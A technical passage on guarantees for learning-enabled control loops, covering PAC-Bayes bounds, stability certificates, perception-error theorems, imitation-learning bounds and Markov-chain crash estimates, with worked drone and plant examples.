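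J_new(P) ≤ J_train(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

The square root is therefore an upper limit on the conditions gap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior, and it acts as a penalty for fitting the training environments closely. If the prior gives equal weight to M controllers and training selects one of them, the divergence is ln M, so a divergence of 10 corresponds to choosing one controller out of about 22,000.

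For 1,000 environments, a divergence of 10 and 99% confidence, the calculation is as follows.

1. With δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(2√1,000/0.01) = ln 6,325, or about 8.75.
2. Adding the divergence gives 18.75.
3. Dividing by 2N = 2,000 gives 0.0094.
4. The square root is 0.097, so the margin is about 0.10.

If the controllers crash in 5% of the 1,000 training environments, their expected crash rate in new ones is at most about 15%, which is the training rate plus a margin of 0.097. Four times as many environments would roughly halve the margin, to 0.049. For a controller chosen before anyone looked at the environments, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.048, so about half of the 0.097 comes from using the same environments for both training and evaluation.

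The bound requires the environments to be independent, but not the images within a flight, so it avoids the problem that makes held-out accuracy unreliable in a loop. The length of the flight does not appear in the formula. The cost already includes every effect of feedback because the engineer measured it while the controller was steering.

If each flight is one observation, a flight with thousands of labels provides only one cost value, so collecting a large sample requires many flights. For a bound over canyons, all 180 scans that Poonawala and colleagues recorded would count as a single environment, because they came from the same canyon.

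The engineer must also be able to compute how well each controller would have performed in each training environment. This usually requires a simulator, and the bound then applies to new simulated environments. It applies to real environments only to the extent that the simulator reproduces their distribution. Finally, the result bounds an average over environments. An expected crash rate of 15% could mean a 15% risk in every canyon, or a certain crash in 15% of canyons and none elsewhere.

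### Replacing one training example

Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, keeps the plant fixed and considers how differently the loop would behave if one of the N training examples were replaced. In learning theory, a training method has *uniform stability* η if such a replacement never changes the loss on any example by more than η. This property is separate from the stability of a plant.

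A small η limits the difference between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss on a new example. If every loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss − training loss ≤ η + (Nη + M) √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The bound shrinks to zero with more data if η falls in proportion to 1/N. Fabiani's contribution is to calculate η for a dynamical system, using tools from robust control.

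#### The sensitivity system

His system has a linear part and a learned part Φ. Leaving out a direct path from command to measurement, which he also allows, the equations are

x(next) = Ax + BΦ(y, S), with y = Cx,

where S is the training set. A second copy of the system starts from the same state but uses a controller trained on S′, which differs from S in one example. Write x′ and y′ for its state and measurement, and Δx for x − x′. The difference between the two copies then evolves as

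Δx(next) = AΔx + B(ν + w).

The term ν = Φ(y, S) − Φ(y′, S) is the difference in commands when one controller receives two different measurements, and w = Φ(y′, S) − Φ(y′, S′) is the difference when two controllers receive the same measurement. So w acts on the loop like an outside disturbance, such as wind on a drone, while ν carries earlier differences forward.

Fabiani makes two assumptions about the controller. The first limits how strongly its output can respond to a change in its input, for example by a maximum slope. Control theorists write such limits as integral quadratic constraints. The second is that replacing one training example changes the output by at most ζ for any measurement. He shows that ζ falls in proportion to 1/N for several common training methods, including kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples.

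#### The certificate

The proof uses an energy-like function V = ΔxᵀPΔx of the difference between the copies, much as a stability proof uses a Lyapunov function. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix P and numbers ρ and γ such that, for every difference the assumptions allow,

V(next) ≤ ρ²V + γ|w|².

Each step then retains at most a fraction ρ² of the old difference and adds a limited amount of new difference. If ρ is less than 1, the total cannot build up without limit, and

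η ≤ κ · ζ · √( γ / (λ(1 − ρ²)) ).

Here κ is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the final state, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. The square root is the *dynamical gain*, the factor by which the loop amplifies the difference that one training example makes. For a fixed ρ, finding the smallest γ is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve, and searching over ρ then gives the best certificate.

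The gain is easier to interpret in a small example where the plant is x(next) = 0.5x + Φ(x), the slope of Φ stays between −0.3 and 0.3, and ζ = 2/N.

1. The slope limit gives |ν| ≤ 0.3|Δx|, so |Δx(next)| ≤ 0.8|Δx| + |w|.
2. Let V = Δx². Then V(next) ≤ 0.8V + 5w², because 0.8Δx² + 5w² exceeds (0.8|Δx| + |w|)² by (0.4|Δx| − 2|w|)², which is never negative.
3. So ρ² = 0.8, γ = 5 and λ = 1, and the dynamical gain is √(5/0.2) = 5.
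4. With 1,000 training examples, ζ is 0.002, and the two copies never differ by more than 0.01.

If the slope could reach 0.45, the same steps would give a gain of 20. At a slope of 0.5, differences would no longer shrink to zero, and no certificate with ρ below 1 would exist.

With κ = M = 1 and 99% confidence, the generalisation bound for a gain of 5 is 1.07 at 1,000 examples, which is uninformative because no loss exceeds 1. At 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.11 for a gain of 5 but still 0.39 for a gain of 20. The loop's dynamics can therefore greatly increase the amount of data needed for the guarantee.

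The matrix P matters when there are several state variables, because the distance between the two copies can grow for a step even if it later vanishes. This happens in one of Fabiani's examples, which comes from the heavy-ball method, an optimisation algorithm with momentum. The difference between the copies has two components and evolves according to the matrix with rows (½, −¼) and (1, 0). A difference of (1, 0) becomes (½, 1), which is longer, and then (0, ½), which is half the original length. A proof that required the ordinary distance to shrink at every step would fail here, but a suitable P gives a certificate.

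#### A learned controller

To test the idea on control, Fabiani simulated a plant with two state variables and one input. A fixed linear controller stabilised it, and an expert added the correction −0.6 tanh(x₁ − x₂). He used kernel ridge regression to learn this correction from samples of 25 to 1,000 states, drawn uniformly from a square. For each sample size, he tried 30 replacements of a single example and recorded the largest change in the learned correction and the largest change in the plant's state after 40 steps from the same initial state.

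Both changes fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, which agrees with the theory's prediction that the loop will pass on the decline in ζ. This support is limited because Fabiani computed no certificate for this loop and reported no control cost. The simulation shows how the difference depends on N, but not whether the predicted gain is accurate.

His constants also allow a calculation that he does not report. Near the target, tanh(x₁ − x₂) is almost equal to x₁ − x₂, so the loop with the expert's own correction is approximately

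x₁(next) = 1.1x₁ + 0.2x₂,
x₂(next) = −1.15x₁ + 0.7x₂.

This system oscillates, and each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by the square root of the determinant. The determinant is 1.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 1, so the expert's loop is on the edge of instability near the target. From Fabiani's starting state, x₂ still swings to about 0.3 on either side of zero towards the end of the 40 steps. A learned correction slightly steeper than the expert's would make small oscillations grow. If the learned correction matched the expert's slope exactly, no certificate with ρ below 1 could exist. The sensitivity to data still fell as 1/N in this loop, so a low sensitivity after 40 steps does not show that the loop is well damped.

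#### Why insensitivity to data is not good control

The bound limits only the difference between expected loss and training loss, so both can be high. Suppose the controller always outputs 1, regardless of its training data. In the plant x(next) = 0.5x + Φ(x), the state then settles at 2, although the target is zero. Replacing a training example does not change the controller, so ζ and η are both zero. The certificate therefore holds even though the controller performs badly on both training data and new data.

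If the plant were x(next) = 1.2x and the controller did nothing, a state of 1 would grow to about 1,470 in 40 steps. Two copies of the system with different training data would still follow the same trajectory, because they start from the same state. Measured sensitivity can therefore be zero while the plant diverges.

Fabiani distinguishes sensitivity from other aims. In his experiments with optimisation algorithms, settings that gave faster convergence could also give a much larger certified gain. An engineer needs both a low cost on the training data and a small η.

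The choice of loss is also difficult in control, because the bound requires a loss that compares the system's final state with a training example. This makes sense when the system is a training algorithm, since its final state is a set of model parameters that can be scored on a new example. A drone's final state is a heading and an offset, and flights are not usually scored by comparing these with a training example. Fabiani's control example does not specify such a loss.

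Classifiers with fixed commands do not fit the framework well either. Replacing one training example may move a border by only a tenth of a degree, but the command jumps from one fixed value to another for states between the old and new borders. Since ζ is the largest change at any measurement, it does not shrink as 1/N, however little the border moves. A steering rule that varies smoothly with the classifier's probabilities, like the one Smolyanskiy's team used, would fit the framework better.

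### The canyon drone under each definition

The canyon drone's two border designs let us compare the four definitions. In a long bend with a 5-metre radius, the drone leaves the safe set with upright borders at 15 degrees but stays inside it with tilted ones.

Whether a loop is structurally stable depends on which canyon the engineer starts with. In a straight canyon, a drone with upright borders that points along the path keeps its offset indefinitely. A bend with a radius of 100 metres changes the equations only slightly, but it carries the drone half a metre sideways in about 20 seconds, so the loop is not structurally stable. Strictly speaking, the loop with tilted borders is not structurally stable either. In the straight canyon the drone can hold any offset up to 25 centimetres, while in even the slightest bend it ends at a single offset, although this change does no harm.

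If the engineer increases the bend's radius from 5 metres to 6, the drone with tilted borders still settles and the one with upright borders still slides out. Structural stability preserves bad behaviour as well as good, so the engineer must check separately that the original behaviour is acceptable.

Suppose a supervisor can choose between the two designs while the drone flies. If its score is the largest heading error so far, the score for upright borders stays at about 15 degrees throughout the slide, so the supervisor has no reason to reject them and the score is not cost-detectable. A score based on the offset grows by about 8 centimetres a second. If the supervisor switches to tilted borders at 40 centimetres, the drone turns back towards the path and stays in the safe set. With a threshold of 60 centimetres, the supervisor would still detect the failing controller, but only after the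 drone had left the safe set.

To apply PAC-Bayes control, the engineer simulates both designs in 1,000 canyons, half of them straight and half with one long 5-metre bend. Each flight starts on the centre line, pointing along the path, and fails if the drone leaves the safe set. About half the flights fail with upright borders and none fail with tilted ones. If the prior gives each design equal weight, selecting one has a divergence of ln 2, and the bound adds a margin of 0.07 to the average failure rate. So, with 99% confidence, the drone with tilted borders will leave the safe set in at most 7% of new canyons from this source. But if all 1,000 canyons were straight, neither design would fail and both would receive the same bound, which would not apply to canyons with bends.

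Sensitivity to training data does not reliably distinguish the designs. Suppose replacing one labelled scan moves an upright border from 15 to 15.1 degrees. In the 5-metre bend, the two resulting drones are about 3 millimetres apart when they leave the safe set. Both have failed, even though the final state hardly depends on the training example.

Only the offset-based score and the simulated flights in bends lead the engineer to choose the tilted borders. Both do so because someone decided to measure the offset, and for the PAC-Bayes result someone also had to include canyons with bends in the training set.

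## Conditions under which small prediction error guarantees good behaviour

For some systems, theorems show how accurate the perception must be to meet a closed-loop requirement. If the perception error stays below a certain size, the plant stays within a certain distance of its path. Most of these theorems concern networks that estimate a position or output a continuous command, and most apply only when the error is small everywhere the plant goes, not only on average. Part of the reasoning also applies to classifiers.

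### Perception error as a disturbance

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, study a plant whose motion engineers understand well but whose sensor is a camera. The state changes according to

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k,

where A and B are known matrices, u_k is the command at step k and w_k is the effect of a disturbance such as wind. A learned *perception map* p turns each image z into an estimate of part of the state, such as the position, written Cx. The estimate has an error e, so p(z) = Cx + e.

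The controller can now treat the map as an ordinary noisy sensor. Control theory has standard methods for sensors whose error has a known limit, but a network may be accurate near its training images and badly wrong elsewhere. Dean and colleagues therefore assume that the error is at most R₀ at the training states, and that within a radius r of any training state it changes by at most S per unit of distance. The error at a distance s ≤ r from a training state is then at most R₀ + Ss.

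Their Lemma 4.1 gives the effect of these errors on the motion:

‖x − x_d‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x_d‖ + ‖Φ_xe‖ · ‖e‖.

- x is the trajectory that the plant actually follows.
- x_d is a sequence of training states that the plant should stay near.
- x̂ is the trajectory that the plant would follow under the same disturbances if perception were perfect.
- e is the sequence of perception errors.
- Φ_xe is the closed loop's response to perception errors. Its size ‖Φ_xe‖ is the largest deviation that errors of size 1 or less can cause.

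The size of a trajectory or a sequence of errors is its largest value at any time. The planned deviation ‖x̂ − x_d‖ is written h, and the gain ‖Φ_xe‖ is written g. The gain g measures how much the loop amplifies a perception error, much as Fabiani's dynamical gain measures how much the loop amplifies a change to a training example.

#### The theorem and its circular look

The lemma keeps the plant near the training states if the errors are small, and the errors are small if the plant is near the training states. Each statement seems to need the other first. Theorem 4.2 gives a condition under which both hold:

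g ≤ (1 − h/r) / (S + R₀/r).

Under this condition, the perception error never exceeds

γ = (Sh + R₀) / (1 − Sg),

and the plant never moves further than (h + gR₀)/(1 − Sg) from the training states, which is at most r. The formula for γ printed in the paper has h in place of Sh, but the paper's own proof leads to Sh.

The proof compares whole trajectories. Going through it one step at a time shows why it is not circular.

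1. At the first step the plant is within h of a training state, so the error is at most R₀ + Sh, which is no more than γ.
2. Suppose that every error before step k was at most γ. The state at step k depends only on those earlier errors, so by the lemma it is within h + gγ of a training state.
3. The theorem's condition makes this distance at most r, so the limit on the slope still applies.
4. The error at step k is therefore at most R₀ + S(h + gγ), which is exactly γ.
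5. The same argument then covers step k + 1, and so on without end.

For example, let r be 1 metre, h 30 centimetres, R₀ 5 centimetres and S 0.2, so that each metre away from the training data adds at most 20 centimetres of error. The condition allows a gain of up to 2.8. With a gain of 2, the error stays below 19 centimetres and the plant stays within 67 centimetres of the training states.

If S is 0.4, the largest allowed gain falls to 1.56 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the network is just as accurate on its training states. Perfect accuracy on those states (R₀ = 0) would raise the limit only to 1.75. The engineer needs a network whose error grows more slowly or a controller with a lower gain.

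Dean and colleagues build the condition into the controller's design, so the design becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve approximately. A controller that reacts weakly to the camera has a low g but corrects less of the wind's effect, which increases h.

#### Simulated tests

They tested the method on two simulated tasks with the same simple dynamics, in which the controller sets the acceleration in two directions. In one task, the images showed a blurry white circle on a black background, and a linear map estimated the circle's position. In the other, the images came from a dashboard camera in the driving simulator CARLA. They tried two ways of estimating position from these images. One was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 examples, and the other was visual odometry, which matches features of a new image with those of stored images taken from known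 positions.

Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the theorem's condition kept the simulated vehicle in a bounded region around the training data. Standard controllers that ignored how the error varies with position moved the vehicle away from the data, until perception and control both failed. Both kinds of controller used the same perception map, so its accuracy on recorded data cannot explain the difference. Visual odometry may break the assumption about the slope when feature matching fails, but the robust controller kept it working too. None of the tests used a classifier, and the simulated vehicle had far simpler dynamics than a real car.

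#### Whether the condition is too strict

Such conditions are often much stricter than a particular system needs, but Dean and colleagues show that theirs cannot be relaxed in general. For a class of systems with perfect perception at the target state, they construct an error with slope S for which the target is asymptotically stable only if g is less than 1/S.

For example, in the one-variable plant x(next) = 1.2x + u, a controller can try to cancel the motion by setting u to −1.2 times the estimated state. Then x(next) = −1.2e, so g is 1.2 and the limit on S is 0.83. If the network's estimate is only 30% of the true state, S is 0.7 and the state shrinks by 16% a step. If the estimate is only 10% of the true state, S is 0.9 and the state grows by 8% a step. Both networks have no error at zero and tiny errors close to it.

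The plant and the sensor also limit how far an engineer can reduce the gain. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) describes experiments with a cart that balances a pole.

The controllers in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* worked from camera or depth images. As perception became harder and the estimates noisier, the largest angle from which the controllers could recover the pole shrank. One kind of model reached its best achievable performance with a few hundred data points, so the results give little reason to expect that more data alone would have removed the limit.

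### Why the average error is not enough

The theorem limits the largest error, while a held-out test usually measures the average error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) uses an extreme example to show why this difference matters. The plant has one state variable and is unstable without control. The perception map is exact between −r and r except at a single state x̄, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero at r and beyond. Its average error is zero on states drawn at random from the interval.

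A sequence of targets inside the interval can still make the plant diverge. The first target brings the plant to x̄, where the controller reads zero and makes no correction. The next target takes it to r, where the controller reads zero again, and the state then grows without limit. A real plant would almost never land on one exact point, but it can easily land in a narrow range, as the made-up plant did when classifier B mislabelled the states between 3.4 and 3.7.

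Dean and Recht obtain a worst-case guarantee by spreading the training data evenly. During training, a second sensor, simple but noisy, supplies the labels and helps steer the plant to positions all over the region. The perception map then estimates a new position as a weighted average of the labels of similar images. With T samples, the guaranteed excess cost in closed loop falls roughly in proportion to

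T^(−1/(p+4)),

where p is the number of state variables that affect the image. If only two coordinates matter, halving the guarantee takes 64 times as many samples. With six, for position and orientation in space, it takes 1,024 times as many.

Their simulations also show control failing where training data are sparse. A drone with a downward-facing camera, trained on circles at least 35 metres in radius, could follow an ellipse with a short half-axis of 38 metres but not one of 32 metres. Its errors grew as it entered the sparsely sampled area, and it did not recover even though its perception briefly worked again. A simulated car failed on a path inside the sampled area because the training data contained too few headings at each position.

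### From imitation error to tracking error

A similar argument applies when a network copies an expert's commands instead of estimating a position. The argument relies on incremental stability, which keeps two trajectories close if their commands are close. In the strong form used by Simchowitz and colleagues, if two trajectories start from the same state and their commands never differ by more than Δ, their states differ by at most CΔ/(1 − ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the loop amplifies the difference by a factor G of at most 10.

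The result depends on which closed loop has this property.

If the loop with the learned policy is incrementally stable, the expert can be treated as the learned policy plus a disturbance, which is the difference between the two policies' commands at the states the expert visits. The tracking error is then at most G times the largest such difference. An engineer can measure this difference on expert data, so the argument is not circular. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, analyse training methods that impose this kind of stability constraint, and find that the expert's own stability determines how the error bound depends on the length of a run. But such constraints are hard to enforce in practice, and Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, note that the 2021 implementation used heuristics instead.

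If only the loop with the expert is known to be stable, we can treat the learned policy as the expert plus a disturbance, which is the difference between the two policies at the states the learned policy visits. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore require the policies to agree closely throughout a tube around the expert's path. For a loop with gain G, if the policies differ by at most ε/G at every state within ε of the path, the tracking error never exceeds ε.

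Expert data lie on the path, not throughout the tube. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore train the network to match the expert's derivatives as well as its commands, so that the two policies also agree nearby. Suppose the commands differ by at most e₀ on the path, and the difference grows by at most s per unit of distance from it. The tracking error E then satisfies E ≤ G(e₀ + sE), which gives

E ≤ Ge₀ / (1 − Gs)

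when Gs is less than 1. This has the same form as the limit on the plant's deviation in Theorem 4.2, with no planned deviation. Matching commands alone leaves s unknown, which is how Simchowitz and colleagues could construct plants on which errors grow exponentially.

The method needs an expert whose derivatives are available or can be estimated from nearby states. A planning algorithm can supply them, but a human pilot usually cannot.

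#### When average error does carry over

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove a bound that uses average error. Their plant is linear with Gaussian noise, and both the expert and the learned controller multiply the state by a fixed matrix. The excess risk R is half the mean squared difference between their commands on the expert's states. If R is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest squared tracking error over T steps is at most of order

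J² ‖B‖² log(T/δ) · R.

Here B is the matrix through which commands act on the plant. J, the sum of ‖A_cl^t‖ over all steps t ≥ 0, measures how long disturbances last in the expert's loop. A_cl is the matrix that maps each state to the next under the expert.

With one state variable, J is 1/(1 − |a|), where a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step.

| Share remaining after a step | J | Factor J² in the bound |
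|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The same prediction error therefore allows 50 times as much tracking error in the last loop as in the first. Zhang and colleagues report that this dependence on J is tight, so a better proof would not remove it.

A small average prediction error is enough to guarantee good behaviour here because the controllers are linear. Noise pushes the expert's plant in every direction, so two controller matrices that give similar commands on average must have similar entries, and then they give similar commands at every state of moderate size. A deep network, unlike a linear controller, can be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one narrow range.

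The multi-task part of the work reduces R when demonstrations of the target task are scarce. Several experts control the same plant for different purposes, and the learner uses all their data to find a few shared features. In one simulation, the controller mapped 50 readings to two commands, so learning it directly meant fitting 100 numbers. After learning four shared features from nine other experts, the learner had to fit only eight numbers from the target expert's data. This lowered the tracking error and raised the share of learned controllers that were stable, especially with few demonstrations.

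#### An extension from 2026

These imitation results assume that the machine has the same dynamics in operation as in training. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) add protection against a machine that differs from its model. An adaptive controller estimates and counteracts unexpected forces, which keeps the distribution of real states within a known distance of the intended distribution. Training then matches the expert's commands and derivatives under the worst distribution within that distance, and adds a term for safety. They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe regions.

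The guarantee has two weak points. First, the allowed distance is measured from the expert's path, but the learned policy follows a slightly different one, so the engineer may have to enlarge the allowed distance by an uncertain amount. Second, part of the distance comes from random noise. At each step, the proof multiplies the squared effect of past noise by L², where L limits how fast the learned loop can move two states apart. If L is 1.05, this part of the bound grows about 17,000-fold over 100 steps.

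### What changes for a classifier

A classifier with fixed commands does not satisfy the smoothness assumptions of these imitation theorems, because its command jumps at every switching surface.

The step-by-step argument still works for fixed commands. If the classifier gives the designer's label at every state in some set, and the designer's labels always keep the plant in that set, then the classifier keeps it there too, because the first wrong label would have to occur inside the set, where every label is correct. For example, if correct labels keep a drone within 20 centimetres of its path, a classifier that is right at every state within 20 centimetres of the path will also keep it that close.

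Such a margin is useful when the planned path stays clear of every border. But a controller that works by switching keeps returning to its borders, and no trained classifier places them perfectly. For such a controller, the engineer needs a limit on how far each learned border can be from the intended one, and a design that tolerates either label in the region between the two. The band in the canyon study serves this purpose.

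The plant x(next) = 1.2x − b shows how such a limit also limits tracking error. Suppose the classifier is right at every state more than m from zero, and may give either label at states closer to zero.

1. From a state within m of zero, the worst label takes the plant to a distance of at most 1.2m + 1.
2. From a state between m and 1.2m + 1, the correct label takes it either within 1 of zero or to a distance of at most 1.2(1.2m + 1) − 1 = 1.44m + 0.2.
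3. This is no more than 1.2m + 1 as long as m is at most 10/3.

A plant that starts within 1.2m + 1 of zero therefore stays within that distance, and each additional 0.1 of uncertainty about the border adds 0.12 to the possible tracking error.

Average accuracy can give m if the classifier's form is restricted, just as it could for linear controllers. Suppose the classifier has a single threshold at c, and the tester draws states uniformly between −5 and 5. The classifier mislabels the states between 0 and c, so an accuracy of 97% means that c is 0.3 from zero, and the plant stays within 1.36. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 independent test states raises this bound to 1.52. Classifier B also scored 97%, but its errors lay far from zero and the plant diverged from 16% of starts. The same score guarantees a bound for the first classifier only because we know that it has a single threshold.

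Some methods can show that a classifier's label stays the same for every image within a certain distance of a given one. To convert this margin into metres of movement, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the image changes as the machine moves, which Dean and Recht assume. If the label is constant within 2 units of image distance and the image changes by at most 10 units per metre, the label is constant within 20 centimetres. This calculation does not cover changes that can alter the image without any movement, such as a shadow or a change of weather.

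### Whether accuracy reduces robustness

In the theorems so far, lower error is an advantage, other things being equal. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) argues that tuning an estimator for the highest accuracy makes it more fragile when conditions change.

In a linear system whose camera-based readings contain random noise, a filter can estimate the state by predicting it from a model and then correcting the prediction with the new reading. The filter's gain K determines how much weight the reading gets. A filter is accurate if its mean squared estimation error is low under the noise seen in training, and robust if this error rises little when the variance of the noise rises. The Kalman filter is the most accurate filter of this kind, and any filter that is less sensitive to the noise variance is provably less accurate.

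The effect is easy to calculate for one state variable. Let the state x follow x(next) = 0.9x plus random noise of variance 1, and let the camera's noise in training also have variance 1.

| Gain K | Error in training conditions | Rise in error per unit of extra noise variance | Error if the noise variance is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman filter) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.64 |
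| 0 (ignores the camera) | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

The filter with a gain of 0.4 is worse in training conditions but better once the variance exceeds about 1.74. Low sensitivity to camera noise is not an aim in itself. The filter in the last row ignores the camera, so the noise does not affect it, but it has the largest error in both conditions.

Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern when a simulated vehicle followed a path. The controller with the Kalman filter did better under the expected noise, but one with a more cautious filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as high. They also took perception errors from CARLA in clear and rainy weather, which did not follow the bell curve that the theorem assumes. Among six filters, those that were more accurate in clear weather again lost more in rain.

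The title claims more than the theorem establishes. The proof covers estimation error, and the evidence of a trade-off for closed-loop cost is only numerical. Conditions change only in the size of the random noise. There is no constant offset like the one in Malili's experiments, where giving the sensor less weight often failed to protect the robot. "Accuracy" here is also unrelated to the share of correct labels. Most importantly, the theorem compares different filters for the same camera and perception map. If a better network reduces the noise and the gain stays the same, the error falls and the sensitivity does not change. The result is a reason to avoid tuning a filter too closely to its training conditions, but it does not justify choosing a less accurate network.

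### Testing the assumptions on a real system

To use these theorems, an engineer has to check quantities that a held-out test does not measure. Most are maxima, which are hard to estimate because the largest value in a sample may be well below the true maximum. Dean and colleagues point out that the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, often fails for maxima.

For the slope S, they give a correction. Let Ŝ be the largest slope seen in the tests, ε the largest distance from any state to the nearest tested one, L a limit on how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and τ a distance from the training state beyond which the true maximum slope occurs. Then

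S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ.

In the earlier example with a gain of 2, suppose Ŝ = 0.2, L = 0.5 and τ = 50 centimetres. Testing to within 5 centimetres gives a corrected slope of 0.27, which just satisfies the theorem, but testing to within 10 centimetres gives 0.34, which is too large. By the paper's count, the finer test needs about 400 points around each training state with two state variables and 160,000 with four, and L and τ are still assumed rather than tested.

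The table lists possible tests. The first six rows apply to a perception map that estimates the state, the seventh to imitation, and the last two to classifiers.

| Assumption | Possible test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the plant's motion | Apply known commands and compare the motion with the model, using an accurate external tracking system | Wear, a new payload or a weak battery |
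| The same state always gives nearly the same image | Return to surveyed positions at different times and in different weather | Conditions that did not occur during the tests |
| The error at training states is at most R₀ | Measure it at every training state and take the largest value | Errors in the reference measurements |
| The error grows by at most S per unit of distance | Move the machine around each training state and apply the correction above | A narrow range of large errors between test points |
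| The planned path stays within h of the training data | Simulate the path with perfect perception and the strongest expected disturbances | Stronger disturbances |
| The loop's gain is at most g | Add one brief error to the estimate, record the deviation at each later step and add up the absolute values | Nonlinear effects of larger errors |
| The loop with the learned policy is incrementally stable | Start pairs of runs from slightly different states and check that they converge | Pairs of states that nobody tried |
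| Each learned border lies within its band | Move the machine slowly across the border at many places and record where the label changes | Places where the border bends between crossings |
| No wrong labels occur away from the borders | Label a dense grid of states throughout the region where the plant will operate | Patches smaller than the grid spacing |

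## Estimating closed-loop behaviour from error rates, simulation and trials

Several of the assumptions in the last table concern every state in a region, so nobody can test them completely. An engineer who cannot establish them can still estimate how often the loop will fail. One way is to use the labelled test set to calculate a separate error rate for each situation the plant can be in, instead of a single overall accuracy.

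### A chain with three states

Suppose a drone is in one of three states: at the centre of its path, off-centre or crashed. The classifier gives one label per step. A wrong label at the centre has probability *a* and moves the drone off-centre. A wrong label off-centre has probability *b* and crashes the drone, while a correct one returns it to the centre. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

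The mean time to a crash follows in four steps.

1. Let T be the mean number of steps to a crash from the centre, and U the mean number from off-centre.
2. From the centre, one step passes and the drone then stays or moves off-centre, so T = 1 + (1 − a)T + aU.
3. From off-centre, one step passes and the drone then returns or crashes, so U = 1 + (1 − b)T.
4. Putting the second equation into the first gives T = (1 + a)/(ab).

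The held-out accuracy depends on the mix of test images. If 95% come from the centre and 5% from off-centre, the accuracy is 0.95(1 − a) + 0.05(1 − b), where a and b are the error rates on centre and off-centre images.

| Classifier | a | b | Held-out accuracy | Mean steps to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% | 420 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.4 | 96.1% | about 128 |
| First, if errors persist | 0.05 | 0.5 just after an error | 95% | 42 |

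The second classifier is more accurate than the first but crashes the drone more than three times as often. As with the made-up plant, measuring accuracy in flight would still rank the second classifier higher, because 97.3% of its labels in flight are correct, compared with 95% for the first.

Both error rates affect the mean time about equally, but b hardly affects the accuracy. Halving b in the first classifier doubles the mean time to 840 steps and raises the accuracy by an eighth of a percentage point. Halving a instead raises the mean time to 820 steps and the accuracy to 97.4%.

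The last row of the table covers errors that persist. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera in a tenth of the test images, wherever the drone is, and the classifier mislabels half of those and no others. Its error rate is then 5% in both states, the same as the first classifier's. But if the sun is still in view one step after an error, the next label is wrong with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05. If we again treat the steps at the centre as independent, the drone lasts only 42 steps on average.

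Recorded flights can show whether errors are independent or persist, which a test on separate images cannot. Of 100 errors at the centre, about five would be followed immediately by another if errors were independent, and about 50 if they persisted.

Even if errors are independent, the estimate depends on the smaller part of the test set. Only 500 of the 10,000 test images show the off-centre view. If the classifier mislabels 25 of those, the 95% range for b is about 3.1% to 6.9%, so the mean time could be between about 300 and 680 steps. The same test gives the overall accuracy to within half a percentage point.

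*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) proposes a cautious way to handle such uncertainty for binary classifiers and object detectors. The method uses labelled data to build a perception model whose range of behaviour includes the true system's, then computes a lower bound on the probability that the loop meets its specification. In the three-state chain, this means using the upper end of the range for each error rate, with a at 5.4% and b at 6.9%, which gives a mean time of about 280 steps.

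### From a confusion matrix to a probability of success

Developers often already have the necessary error rates in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each label for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate from this table the probability that a machine meets its requirements.

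Their example models a car on a road divided into 65 cells. Next to cell 57 there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. In any case, it must not stop earlier. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

1. For each position and speed of the car and each possible label, find the next position and speed under the controller.
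2. Give that transition the label's probability, taken from the confusion matrix for the true class. If several labels lead to the same transition, add their probabilities.
3. Give the resulting Markov chain to a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability that a chain satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

In one of the paper's confusion matrices, the classifier recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports another object with probability 2/15 and reports nothing with probability 3/15. At each step, the car can change its speed by only one cell per step. If it starts at ten cells per step, it needs all 55 cells of available road to stop. The label "object" also slows the car, so to stop in time it needs nine consecutive labels of "pedestrian" or "object", followed by "pedestrian" at the last step. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%.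 With the same classifier, a car that never exceeds one cell per step stops 67% of the time, because it needs only one correct label in the right place.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall. Raising recall for pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but it also lowered precision, so the car stopped more often when nobody was there. Maximising either measure therefore could not satisfy all the requirements.

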